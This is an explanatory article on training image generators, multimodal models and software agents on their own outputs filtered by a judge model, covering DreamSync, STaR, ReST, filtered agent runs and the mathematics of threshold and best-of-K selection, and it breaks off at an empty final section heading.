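# Self-improvement by rejection sampling with a multimodal model as judge

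## What the procedure is and why it can work

Self-improvement by rejection sampling trains a generative model on a selection of its own outputs. The model produces several outputs for each request, a test sorts them, and the model trains further on those that pass. In the multimodal version, the test is another model that takes in images as well as text.

A developer asks an image generator for "seven frogs on a lake", and it draws eight pictures. A second model counts the frogs in each one. If it counts seven in only two of the pictures, the developer keeps those two and discards the other six. After doing this for thousands of requests, the developer trains the generator on the kept pictures, which should make it get the count right more often. The developer can then repeat the procedure with the retrained generator.

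The procedure has four steps: sample, judge, keep and retrain. One pass through them is a round. Each picture is a candidate, the request is the prompt, and K is the number of candidates per prompt. The judge is the model that looks at the pictures and gives each one a score, which theoretical papers call the reward. A selection rule then uses the scores to choose the kept set, for instance everything above a threshold or the best of the K. A candidate can also be a written answer to a question about a photograph, or a recording of a software agent at work.

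Most image generators in this research are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the text of the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can yield eight pictures. The judge is usually a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller set of examples, so that outputs like those examples become more probable. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each big table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 numbers to learn instead of a million.

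Counting is a good test case because image generators have long been bad at it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, had people label images from the generator Stable Diffusion v1.5. The labellers rated 34.4% of the images for counting prompts as good, against 70.4% for colour prompts, and the counting prompts included no more than six objects. If a generator draws seven frogs correctly one time in twenty, a batch of eight images has about one chance in three of containing at least one correct picture (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34). If it never draws seven frogs, generating more images doesn't help, because the filter can only select from the images the generator produces.

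Machine learning researchers use the term "rejection sampling" more loosely than statisticians do. In statistics, it is a method for sampling exactly from a target distribution p when one can only draw from another distribution q. One draws y from q, accepts it with probability p(y) / (M·q(y)), where the constant M keeps that fraction from exceeding one, and discards it otherwise. Filtering by a fixed score threshold fits this definition, because the kept candidates are exact draws from the generator's distribution restricted to outputs that the judge passes. Taking the best of K candidates fits it less well, but machine learning researchers still call it rejection sampling. They also use the term for filtering with no training at all. Lee and colleagues drew 16 images per prompt, picked the 4 with the highest scores and called that rejection sampling, while pointing out that it does not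 improve the model.

### Where it came from

The idea is older than generative models. In self-training, a classifier learns from a small labelled set, labels a larger unlabelled set, adds the labels it is most confident about to its training data, and learns again. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, count this among the earliest approaches to learning from partly labelled data. They note that a classifier that accepted all of its own labels at once would perform exactly as it did before. Any improvement therefore comes from selecting which labels to keep. They also note a persistent weakness of the method, that some wrong labels are selected and cause more errors in later rounds.

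*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to language models that reason in writing. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the attempt stays in the training set only if it reaches the known correct answer. On a benchmark of commonsense questions, the resulting model scored 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned model thirty times its size (73.0%). Questions that the model never solves yield no training examples, so Zelikman and colleagues gave it the answers to these as hints and asked it to reason backwards. In preliminary tests, *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) found that such hints produced many more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning.

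*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2023) replaced the answer key with agreement among a model's own attempts, and raised a 540-billion-parameter model from 74.4% to 82.1% on grade-school math. Other work that year filtered by a general score instead of by right and wrong. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, sampled K candidates per prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned on it, for both language models and image generators. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, took their loop from reinforcement learning on growing batches of data, and trained repeatedly on each batch with a rising score threshold. Singh and colleagues simplified ReST to a pass-or-fail filter and restarted from the original model in every round. On competition math and coding problems, their models gained more from their own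 filtered solutions than from human-written ones. *DreamSync* (2023) used vision-language models to score generated images. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) describes ReST as a common part of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on bulk data.

The survey *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into data collection, which includes sampling; data organization, which includes judging candidates and keeping the good ones; and model optimization, which includes retraining. It also grades methods by autonomy, from level 0, where humans collect and curate everything, to level 5, where a model generates and curates both images and text. Most of the multimodal models it covers cannot generate images, so a candidate is typically a written answer about an existing picture. According to the survey, a starting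 model that cannot connect words to the things in a picture produces poor data, and the loop stalls or collapses.

### What happens to the rejects

Reinforcement learning also samples from a model and scores the samples, but algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) learn from the bad samples, which rejection sampling discards before training. PPO repeatedly draws new outputs and adjusts the generator, making outputs that scored above expectation more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Preference training, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known form, also uses bad candidates. It takes two candidates for the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Zelikman and colleagues write STaR as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so every failed attempt is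 multiplied by zero in the update.

Discarding incorrect solutions wastes information. V-STaR, a descendant of STaR, uses them as well. According to *RL-STaR* (2024), it applies DPO to correct and incorrect solutions to train a verifier, which then assesses new ones. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports a gain in test accuracy of 4% to 17% on common math and coding benchmarks.

In exchange, the developer gets a simpler procedure. One frozen copy of the generator produces all the samples for a round, so sampling and training can run at different times and on different machines. Dong and colleagues note that PPO typically holds four models in memory at once, while their method loads one at a time. The developer can also inspect the kept examples before training on them, which Dong and colleagues say helps prevent reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the score.

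### Three kinds of judge

A developer can use a separate model as the judge. This takes extra computation, and the judge makes its own errors, though not necessarily the same ones as the generator. In self-judging, the generator is also the judge. In *UniCorn* (2026), for example, one model proposes the prompts, draws the pictures and scores them. Self-judging requires no second model, but a single error in the model, such as a wrong association about frogs, can affect both the picture and its score.

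The remaining option is an outside check, which does not rest on any model's opinion. Examples are STaR's answer key and running a program to see whether it passes its tests. Outside checks are the most trustworthy filters available within their scope, but that scope can be narrow. *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training* (2026) found that models trained on visual questions with STaR and a related method, R3V, had learned to write reasoning that left out visual details or invented them, because the filter did not check those details. For a painting of frogs there is no answer key at all, which is why people use a vision-language model as the judge.

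### Is judging really easier than generating?

The procedure assumes that a model can recognise a good output more reliably than a generator can produce one. If that assumption is false, the kept outputs are no better than the unfiltered ones.

There are decent reasons to believe that judging an output can be easier than producing it. Checking a completed sudoku takes a moment, while solving one can take an hour. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) applies this point from complexity theory to language models: finding the most probable response to a prompt is intractable in the worst case, but computing the probability of a given response is easy. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates this computational gap from two others. In the factual gap, judging whether a proposed answer is right is easier than recalling the answer. In the aesthetic gap, people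 (and apparently models) can prefer work that they could never have made. Judging a picture of frogs at a lake involves more than one of these gaps, because the number of frogs is either right or wrong, while the look of the lake is a matter of taste.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn the assumption into something measurable. Their generation-verification gap is the average true quality of the candidates after filtering, minus the average true quality before:

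gap = quality(kept candidates) − quality(all candidates)

Suppose 20 of 100 frog pictures are correct, and the judge passes 16 of them along with 24 of the 80 wrong ones. The kept set has 40 pictures, 16 of them correct, so accuracy rises from 20% to 40%, a gap of 20 points. A judge that passed half of each group would leave accuracy at 20% and the gap at zero, no matter how confident its verdicts were. Song and colleagues show that one round of training improves the generator by at least the gap, minus whatever the training step fails to copy from the kept set. They add that selection can only help if the candidates differ in quality.

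Measured this way, the assumption often fails. Song and colleagues drew 128 responses per prompt from text models and had each model check its own responses. On trivia questions, the gap stayed under one percentage point at every model size, even though the largest model answered 41% correctly. Checking should be far easier on small sudoku puzzles, but only the largest models did it well enough to gain anything. A 72-billion-parameter model went from 8.8% correct to about 26% after filtering, while the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family did not improve.

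The trivia result seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues, who found a gap between verifying facts and recalling them. When they fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, the models could verify a fact before they could recall it, though the gap usually closed with more exposure to the fact. Larger models showed the same pattern. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Two differences probably account for much of the disagreement. The gap appears only for facts that a model has half-learned, so averaging over all trivia dilutes it. Davidson and colleagues also supplied the wrong answers themselves, whereas Song and colleagues used the models' own mistakes, which are the kind self-improvement has to deal with and are presumably harder for those models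 to spot.

The evidence for vision is thinner and just as mixed. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that describes a nonexistent clock on a wall, then correctly answers "No" when asked whether the image contains a clock. On 500 photographs, this kind of self-checking cut the share of captions with invented objects from 49.0% to 36.0%. *SRUM* (2025) starts from a similar observation that a model may correctly judge whether a picture fits a prompt and still fail to draw one that does. But *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that vision-language models for medical images frequently accept wrong answers, and *When to Rethink* (2026) found that rewording the checking question, with the model and data unchanged, clearly altered how well self-checking worked.

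The most direct comparison comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*. They wrote questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture. On world knowledge, the open model BAGEL scored 88% in words and 59% in pictures. On instructions to edit an image, it scored 59% in words and 76% in pictures. Answering in words is only a stand-in for judging, but the editing result is a reason not to take for granted that a model judges images better than it generates them.

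Models counted poorly in both words and pictures. The task was to look at, for example, three ducks and two birds and give the answer with the numbers swapped. BAGEL scored 17% in words and 8% in pictures, GPT-5 scored 24% in words, and no model scored above 31%. These models are from 2025, and checking whether a picture shows seven frogs is easier than the swap. Still, the frog example from the start of this section is close to the worst case for a judge, and a developer who wants better counts would benefit from hand-labeling a sample of the generator's own pictures and measuring the gap before training.

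One measurement of the gap is not enough, because the gap can change with retraining. When Song and colleagues mixed models of different sizes, the gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger generator, whose remaining errors are harder to catch. Retraining is supposed to make the generator stronger, which would shrink the gap. On grade-school math, with each model judging itself, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds.

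## A complete run, from prompts to a retrained model

*DreamSync*, the 2023 project that used vision-language models to score generated images, is the simplest complete run to follow. Its models are long out of date, but later projects still go through the same steps. The team trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the larger SDXL, to match their prompts more closely and produce more attractive images. The training used no human labels.

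### Writing the prompts and the questions

A run like this needs thousands of prompts and, for each one, a way to tell whether a picture fits it. Google's language model PaLM 2 produced both. The team showed it five handwritten prompts and asked for similar ones, specifying a length and one of twelve categories, such as counting, food or spatial relations. They repeated this with different examples until they had 28,250 prompts of about 17 words each.

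PaLM 2 then turned each prompt into short questions with known answers, 8.5 per prompt on average. One prompt describes six baseball players, each holding a sheep, in a field of flowers. Its nine questions include whether there are any sheep, how many there are and whether the players are holding them. Finally, PaLM 2 removed questions that had no single clear answer, such as what colour a black and white panda is.

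PaLM 2 wrote the questions from the text of the prompt alone, so a badly written question distorts the scores of every picture for that prompt. The questions also weight some details more than others. Four of the nine questions for the baseball players prompt are about the field and its flowers, and only one is about the number of sheep.

### Sampling and filtering

The generator drew K = 8 pictures per prompt. The team reasoned that K has to be around 1/δ, where δ is the chance that a single picture is faithful to its prompt, and took δ to be roughly 0.1 to 0.2 based on earlier work. At those rates, a batch of eight would contain at least one faithful picture for 57% to 83% of prompts.

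Two judges scored every picture. BLIP-2, a vision-language model, answered the questions. Let F₁ be 1 if its answer to the first question matches the expected answer and 0 if it does not, and so on up to F_N for a prompt with N questions. The paper defines two scores:

mean score = (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N) / N

all-correct score = F₁ × F₂ × … × F_N

Suppose a picture shows six players in a field of flowers, but only five sheep, and BLIP-2 counts correctly. Eight of the nine answers match, so the mean score is 0.89, while the all-correct score is 0. The other judge, VILA, scored each picture for visual appeal. VILA had learned what people find attractive from their comments on images.

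For SDXL, a picture had to reach a mean score of 0.9 and a VILA score of 0.6 to pass. If several pictures for a prompt passed, the team kept only the one with the highest VILA score, so that easy prompts would not fill the training set. A prompt with no passing picture contributed nothing to that round.

At a threshold of 0.9, using a mean score is only slightly more lenient than requiring every answer to be correct. A prompt with nine questions or fewer needs all of them answered correctly, because eight out of nine is below the threshold. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, however, the team lowered the thresholds to 0.85 and 0.5. The picture with five sheep would then pass the faithfulness test, so lowering that threshold by 0.05 can let a miscount into the training data.

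In the first round, more than 25% of the prompts had a picture that passed the filters, and the share rose in later rounds. The published settings for SDXL use 10,000 prompts per round, which means generating 80,000 pictures to obtain 2,000 to 3,000 for training. This yield is much lower than the estimate of δ implies. The VILA threshold probably explains part of the shortfall, and PaLM 2's prompts may have been harder than those used for the estimate.

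### Training and repeating

The team trained SDXL on the kept pictures and their prompts using LoRA at rank 128, which took about four hours on four GPUs. This is ordinary fine-tuning, and the judges' scores are no longer used, so a picture that barely passed counts as much as a perfect one.

The retrained generator then produced the pictures for the next round, and the team trained it further on those that passed. Each round added a new correction on top of the previous one, whereas Singh and colleagues restarted from the original model every time. The DreamSync team stopped after three rounds because the gains were getting smaller. The generator's score on the main benchmark had risen by 1.2 points after one round and by 1.7 after three.

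### What the run achieved

The team measured faithfulness on two benchmarks that, like the filter, use a model to answer questions about each picture. TIFA has about 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions. DSG1K has 1,060 prompts from sources unrelated to the training prompts, and each of its questions covers a single detail. The results for SDXL were as follows.

| Measure | Who judged | Before | After three rounds |
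|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA, mean score | BLIP-2 | 83.5 | 85.2 |
| TIFA, all-correct score | BLIP-2 | 45.5 | 49.2 |
| TIFA, mean score | PaLI | 90.1 | 92.0 |
| DSG1K | PaLI | 83.4 | 86.3 |
| DSG1K | people | 70.9 | 74.3 |
| Visual appeal | VILA | 60.9 | 64.3 |

BLIP-2 selected the training pictures and also scored the standard TIFA test. If BLIP-2 regularly mistakes five sheep for six, a generator trained on its selections can learn to draw five sheep when asked for six and still get a better score. To check for this problem, the team rescored TIFA with a different model, PaLI, and found a gain of about the same size. The gain was larger on DSG1K, which was also scored with PaLI. The improvement in faithfulness is therefore not just an effect of using BLIP-2 for both selection and scoring. The evidence for an improvement in looks is weaker, because VILA both selected the pictures and measured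 the result. ImageReward, a model that predicts which images people prefer, also gave the retrained generator higher scores, but those scores depend on faithfulness as well as looks.

People also found a modest improvement. Three raters per picture answered 8,183 detailed questions about the DSG1K pictures, and the share of correct details rose by 3.4 percentage points. With about eight questions per picture, that is about one more correct detail in every four pictures. In a smaller test, three of the researchers compared pairs of pictures for 200 prompts and chose the picture that fit the prompt better. Their choices split almost evenly, 50.08 to 49.92, and all three agreed on only 42.5% of the prompts. The team concluded that people judge faithfulness more consistently when they answer narrow questions. That seems right, but the near tie also suggests that the improvement is hard to notice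 without a checklist.

Stable Diffusion v1.4 improved less, by 1.0 point on TIFA, 1.2 on DSG1K and 0.3 on visual appeal. After retraining, this older model was still well behind the original SDXL.

The team also tried each judge alone for one round. Filtering with BLIP-2 raised faithfulness from 83.5 to 84.8 and visual appeal from 60.9 to 61.9. Filtering with VILA raised them to 83.8 and 61.7, and filtering with both raised them to 84.7 and 62.8. The gain in faithfulness clearly came from the BLIP-2 filter. Oddly, BLIP-2 also improved appeal slightly more than VILA did, even though it doesn't rate looks. The team guesses that pictures that match their prompts also look better. Alternatively, SDXL's appeal score may go up whenever it trains on its own pictures, regardless of which ones are selected. Training on a random selection would have tested this, but the comparison didn't include it.

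The team showed that the prompts were varied but did not measure diversity in the outputs, so it is unclear whether the retrained generator still draws varied pictures for one prompt. Always keeping the picture that VILA rates highest could plausibly push the generator towards a single style, and the reported scores would not measure this. The team noticed that shadows and fine textures got worse in some pictures. Counting also remained unreliable. When asked for purple fish, the retrained model added them but drew the wrong number.

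### Picking the best pictures without retraining

A developer with a good judge could also skip retraining the generator and show users only the best images from each batch. Lee and colleagues compared retraining with their selection of 4 images from 16, and the results were mixed.

Their judge was a small network trained on human verdicts of "good" or "bad" for about 23,000 images. For the retraining, they did not discard the low-scoring images. They weighted each image by its score and added real images to the training data:

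loss = average over generated images of (−score × log p(image | prompt)) + β × average over real images of (−log p(image | prompt))

Here p is the probability the generator assigns to an image, and β sets the weight of the real images. Filtering is the special case in which every score is 1 or 0 and β is zero.

Nine people then compared sets of four images for each of 120 prompts. In 46% of the comparisons, at least two thirds of them found that the best 4 of 16 images fit the prompt better than 4 random images from the same generator, and the selection did not hurt image quality. The retrained model also beat the original on fit, with a two-thirds majority in 50% of comparisons, but lost slightly on quality, 10% to 15%. When Lee and colleagues compared the retrained model directly with the best 4 of 16 from the original, the retrained model won on fit, 20% to 10%, but lost on quality, 3%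 to 20%. Some of its images were oversaturated or repeated the same object, and the images for one prompt were sometimes more alike than before.

Including real images in the training data limited the loss of realism. Lee and colleagues measured the distance between generated and real images with the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, for which lower is better. The original model had an FID of 13.97. Training on the human-labelled images alone raised it to 26.59, adding more generated images reduced it to 21.02, and adding 625,000 real images reduced it further to 16.76. Adding the real images did not lower the average score for fit.

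Quality suffered partly because the labellers had mainly judged whether an image matched its prompt, so an oversaturated picture of four wolves could get a high score. This matters less when the judge only picks among pictures from an unchanged generator, because the generator's output gets no worse. Retraining on the chosen pictures, however, teaches the generator to produce more oversaturated ones. DreamSync's second judge was a sensible precaution against this.

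Still, retraining can succeed on prompts where picking from several pictures fails. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared an original image generator with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On some kinds of prompt, the picture that a vision-language model picked from 16 original ones did about as well as a single picture from the trained version. But when prompts specified an object's position, people found a correct picture among eight original ones for only 52% of prompts, while a single picture from the trained version was correct for 92%. The trained version also solved 20 prompts that the original had failed 128 times in a row. Retraining by rejection sampling, which does not train on the rejected pictures, might not do as well as reinforcement learning.

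*Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) tested filtering by applying a score threshold of 0.5 to 357,300 training samples for the image model BAGEL, which kept 57.1% of them. The model trained on these did no better than the starting model on several benchmarks, including GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects. Training on all the samples, weighted by score as Lee and colleagues had done, gave better results on every measure. The paper concludes that the gains come from how training uses the score. That may be too broad, since the comparison included only one threshold, and it was lenient compared with DreamSync's filtering, which kept about 3% of pictures.

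### When the candidates are written answers

Written answers take less compute to sample than pictures. Training raises the probability of each word in a kept answer, given the picture, the question and the preceding words. The judge's task changes more, because it has to check the reasoning and the final result as well as what is in the picture.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models*, used this kind of filtering for the last stage of training two small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They had already trained the models with reinforcement learning on detecting objects, classifying images and solving visual math problems, and they wanted the last stage to preserve the models' broader abilities. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy, logical consistency, format and fluency, and the researchers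 kept those that scored above 85. This left 1,520 examples, covering mathematics with and without pictures, science and general knowledge.

The smaller model became more general but worse at its specialities. Its score rose from 0.78 to 0.83 on AI2D, a test on school science diagrams, and from 56.9 to 58.6 on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images. Its accuracy at detecting objects fell from 90.6% to 89.8%. The largest drop was on math problems of an unfamiliar type, from 78.4% to 73.7%. Deng, Zou and colleagues call the loss in task performance minimal, which understates a drop of almost five points.

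These numbers do not measure how much GPT-4o's selection contributed, because the ablations compare the model with and without the whole final stage. That stage also introduced science and general-knowledge questions that the previous stage had lacked, and practice on them might have helped even with unfiltered answers. A single score out of 100 is harder to check than DreamSync's list of questions. An answer that scores 86 could be fluent and well formatted but wrong in one step, and a developer could not tell from the score where the error was.

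### When the candidates are agent runs

A software agent that operates a phone or a browser repeatedly looks at the screen and then clicks or types. Each recorded run holds the screenshots and actions from one attempt at a task. The judge looks at some of the screenshots and accepts the run if it decides that the agent did what the user asked. Training on the accepted runs is usually called filtered behaviour cloning.

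Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, built two kinds of judge. One was GPT-4V, which judged the screenshot directly. In the other, a small vision-language model described the screenshot, and a language model gave a verdict based on the description. They did not give the vision-language model the task, because when they did, it tended to describe things that the task called for but the screenshot did not show.

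On 120 Android tasks, GPT-4V agreed with human verdicts 90.6% of the time, and the best two-part judge 92.9%. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites, each with a handwritten test, the figures were 80.6% and 82.1%. A judge that rejected every WebArena run would have scored higher, at about 85%, because the agent completed only about 15% of the tasks, but it would have left nothing to train on. The share of accepted runs that really succeeded is therefore a more useful measure of a filter than overall agreement.

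Pan and colleagues then trained agents on what the judge accepted. An agent called CogAgent made 737 attempts at 80 iPhone tasks. A two-part judge rated every step, and they kept the steps rated helpful. The agent completed 8 of 52 new tasks before training and 14 afterwards. On Android, a different agent completed 15 of 96 tasks before training and an average of 26 afterwards.

Unlike DreamSync, this study included a control trained on all the samples, without filtering. In that control, the iPhone agent completed 11 tasks and the Android agent 18.9. Filtering by the judge therefore accounts for about half of the improvement on the iPhone and nearly two thirds on Android. The iPhone result depends on a difference of three tasks in a single training run, so the Android result, averaged over three runs, deserves more weight. Surprisingly, unfiltered training also helped, even though self-training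 without selection should change nothing. Pan and colleagues do not explain this improvement.

In a successor study, *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a model also invented the tasks. Claude 3 Sonnet proposed tasks for a website, often knowing only its name. An agent attempted them, and Claude scored each attempt 0 or 1 from the last three screenshots and the agent's final answer. The agent trained on the runs that scored 1 and then made new attempts. Some of the proposed tasks were impossible, such as finding film showtimes on OpenStreetMap, which doesn't list them. Runs on such tasks only waste computation if the judge rejects them, but any run it accepts is a false acceptance.

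The 7-billion-parameter agent was first trained on Claude's demonstrations. Practice on the invented tasks then raised its success rate from 14.9% to 22.3% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, and from 18.0% to 24.6% on an easier version of WebArena. The WebVoyager score has the same weakness as DreamSync's TIFA score, because Claude both selected the runs and graded the test. On WebArena, where programs check the outcome, the gain was nearly as large.

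This study also has some of the best evidence that judging a task can be easier than doing it. Zhou and colleagues replaced Claude with the much weaker Qwen2-VL-7B, which completed only 7.5% of the easier WebArena tasks when it acted as the agent. With Qwen proposing the tasks and judging the runs, the trained agent still improved from 18.0% to 23.1%. That improvement can't have come from imitating a better agent, at least not in this stage.

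The two studies got different results from judging individual steps. Pan and colleagues got good results, and people agreed with their judge on 43 of 50 steps. When Zhou and colleagues had Claude approve single steps, the agent ended up worse than before training. Claude approved too many steps, perhaps because it is hard to tell from one click whether an agent is getting closer to its goal. The studies used different judges, agents and tasks, so this does not rule out judging steps, but judging the final outcome looks like the safer default.

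### How clean are the accepted runs?

Zhou and colleagues had human reviewers check the judge's verdicts, and the reviewers disagreed with 8.6% of them. The error rate was higher among the accepted runs, which are the ones used for training. The judge accepted 24.8% of all runs, and 4.2% of all runs were failures that it had accepted, so about one in six accepted runs was a failure. The agent still improved, which shows that an imperfect filter can be useful.

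Other filters range from poor to excellent. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which no judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least three in ten accepted runs were failures. In *ANCHOR* (2026), people agreed with the filter on 87 of 100 accepted runs, and most of the disagreements were borderline cases. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), 475 of 480 accepted runs were complete successes and the other five were partial successes. That judge also rejected 25 good runs out of another 480, which loses some training data but adds no errors to it. These figures are not strictly comparable, because an agent that fails more often gives its judge more failures to accept by mistake.

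Rosset and colleagues attribute much of their judge's accuracy to a checklist. A language model writes the criteria from the task alone, because a model that writes and scores them together tends to tailor them to what the agent did. The judge then finds the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. Older judges either processed everything at once or used only a few screenshots, and they accepted at least 22% to 45% of failed runs. The new judge accepted between 1% and 8%, and it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The researchers informally estimate that good checklists accounted for about half of the improvement in agreement. In DreamSync, human raters were also more consistent when they had specific questions to answer.

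Checking runs with a program instead of screenshots is not necessarily safer. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested a method in which a model writes a checking program for each task. On scientific software, only 50.9% of the runs that these programs accepted were successes. Zhou and colleagues had seen a similar problem with programs that looked for web addresses that did not exist. VeriCUA's own method inspects the application before writing checks, and it can decline to give a verdict. Its false-positive rate was about a quarter of the first method's. Declining does little harm when a developer is building a training set, because the developer can discard the run.

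Current projects filter for more than success. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) keeps a run only if it passes three judges, which check correctness, efficiency and whether the agent asked the user before irreversible steps such as a payment. On live websites, the correctness judge is the one Rosset and colleagues built, with a threshold of 0.8. It scores how well the agent carried out the task, so an agent that did everything right and then hit a login wall can still pass. On copies of websites that the team controls, the system compares the database before and after the run, and a language model checks that the agent made all the required changes and no others.

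In Fara-1.5, GPT-5.4 performs the tasks, and smaller models learn from its accepted runs. The filter works the same way as in self-improvement, but the small models are copying a stronger one, so their gains are little evidence of how far a model can improve on its own data. *UI-Voyager* (2026) is closer to self-improvement. Over three rounds, its phone agent, a model with 4 billion parameters, went from completing 37% of tasks on the first try to completing 73%. Models of several sizes from the same family supplied the runs for the first round, so some of the early improvement may have come from larger models. In the later rounds, the agent learned from its own successes.

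## What the selection rule does to the training data

As in the agent studies, the quality of the kept samples depends on both the judge and the generator's success rate. A short calculation separates the two effects and predicts how fast the training data can improve from one round to the next.

### Keeping everything above a threshold

Let p be the share of candidates that are good. The judge accepts a share t of the good ones and a share f of the bad ones, so f is the rate of false acceptances. Out of all candidates, a share pt is good and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is bad and accepted. This gives

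good share of the kept set = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of good candidates divided by the number of bad ones:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × t/f

Suppose a fifth of a generator's frog pictures are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The odds that a picture is correct start at 0.25. Selection multiplies them by t/f = 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which gives odds of 1.125, so 53% of the kept set is correct. If the generator learns the kept set exactly, 53% of its next batch will be correct, and two more rounds will raise that to 84% and then 96%.

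This assumes that all wrong pictures are equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that the judge always accepts the same fifth of them, such as those with eight frogs. After one round, these are the only wrong pictures left. The judge accepts all of them again, so the share of correct pictures stays at 53%. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes self-training loops as removing the errors a judge can detect and keeping the rest. The 96% is therefore a best case for a judge with these error rates.

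In *VisionFoundry*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for a multimodal judge, Gemini 3 Pro. They were building a set of synthetic pictures with questions and answers, so they filtered once and did not retrain the image generator. They checked 140 pictures by hand and found that the judge had accepted 99 of the 109 correct ones and 1 of the 31 wrong ones. That makes t/f about 28, and 99% of the accepted pictures were correct.

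This result depends heavily on the quality of the generator, since 78% of the pictures were correct before filtering. If only 20% had been correct, the same judge would have kept a set in which 88% were correct, and if only 1% had been, 22%. The ratio of 28 is also uncertain because it rests on a single false acceptance. Two more would have reduced it to about 9.

*NOVA* (2026), which analyses AI systems that search for new discoveries, also warns that when valid candidates become rare, even a low rate of false acceptances can fill the kept set with invalid ones. The same effect occurs at the level of individual prompts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that an accepted solution to a math problem is more likely to be wrong the weaker the model is on that problem. A developer who measures a judge's precision on easy prompts will therefore overestimate it for hard ones.

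### How much of the kept set the generator learns

Generators learn the kept set only partially. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, trained language models to write small video games and kept only the games that launched without errors. The game engine provided an outside check with no false acceptances, if "good" means only that the game launches. If the models had learned the kept set exactly, every game would have launched after one round of retraining. For their 8-billion-parameter model, the share that launched rose from 4.6% to 9.8% after one round and to 17.5% after two.

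The odds of launching only about doubled each round, partly because the training data always included 111 reference games and the researchers restarted from the original model every time. The calculation is still useful for comparing filters, but a developer should expect much slower progress than it predicts.

### Taking the best of K

Best-of-K selection keeps the candidate with the highest score, whatever that score is. Its effect on the generator's distribution has an exact formula when the score is continuous and ties do not occur. For an output y, let F(y) be the share of the generator's outputs for the same prompt that score lower. For y to win, it has to be one of the K candidates, and the other K − 1 all have to score lower, so

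new probability of y = old probability of y × K × F(y)^(K − 1)

For K = 8, the very best outputs become almost eight times as likely, while an output in the middle of the ranking becomes one sixteenth as likely. Only about the top quarter of outputs become more likely.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that this rule depends only on the ranking of the candidates. A winning score of 0.2 has the same effect as one of 0.95. This protects against a badly scaled score, but if all eight frog pictures are wrong, the least bad one still enters the training set, whereas a threshold would reject them all.

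The standard measure of how far selection moves a distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is the average, over outputs from the new distribution, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old probability. From the formula above, that is log K plus (K − 1) times the average of log F(y). Among the winners, log F(y) averages −1/K, so

KL = log K − (K − 1)/K

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which corresponds to a factor of e (about 2.7) and equals about 1.44 bits. For K = 8, the formula gives 2.08 − 0.88 = 1.2 nats. A threshold that passes a fraction a of the outputs makes each passing output 1/a times as likely, so it moves the distribution by log(1/a) nats. By this measure, taking the best of 8 is about as strong as a threshold that passes 30% of outputs.

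The formula appears without a derivation in a footnote to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and later papers repeated it as an exact result. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, because a generator can produce the same output more than once. Their example is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better one certain, which doubles its probability and moves the distribution by log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.2 nats for K = 8 and keeps growing with K.

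The same limit applies to a pass/fail judge that passes half of the candidates, since it cannot rank the ones that pass. For images with a fine-grained score, the formula should be nearly exact, because an image generator almost never produces the same image twice. According to Beirami and colleagues, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to continuous outputs such as those of diffusion models. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) gives the current version of the result, which is that the formula is an upper bound and is exact for continuous scores.

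### Several rounds of best-of-K

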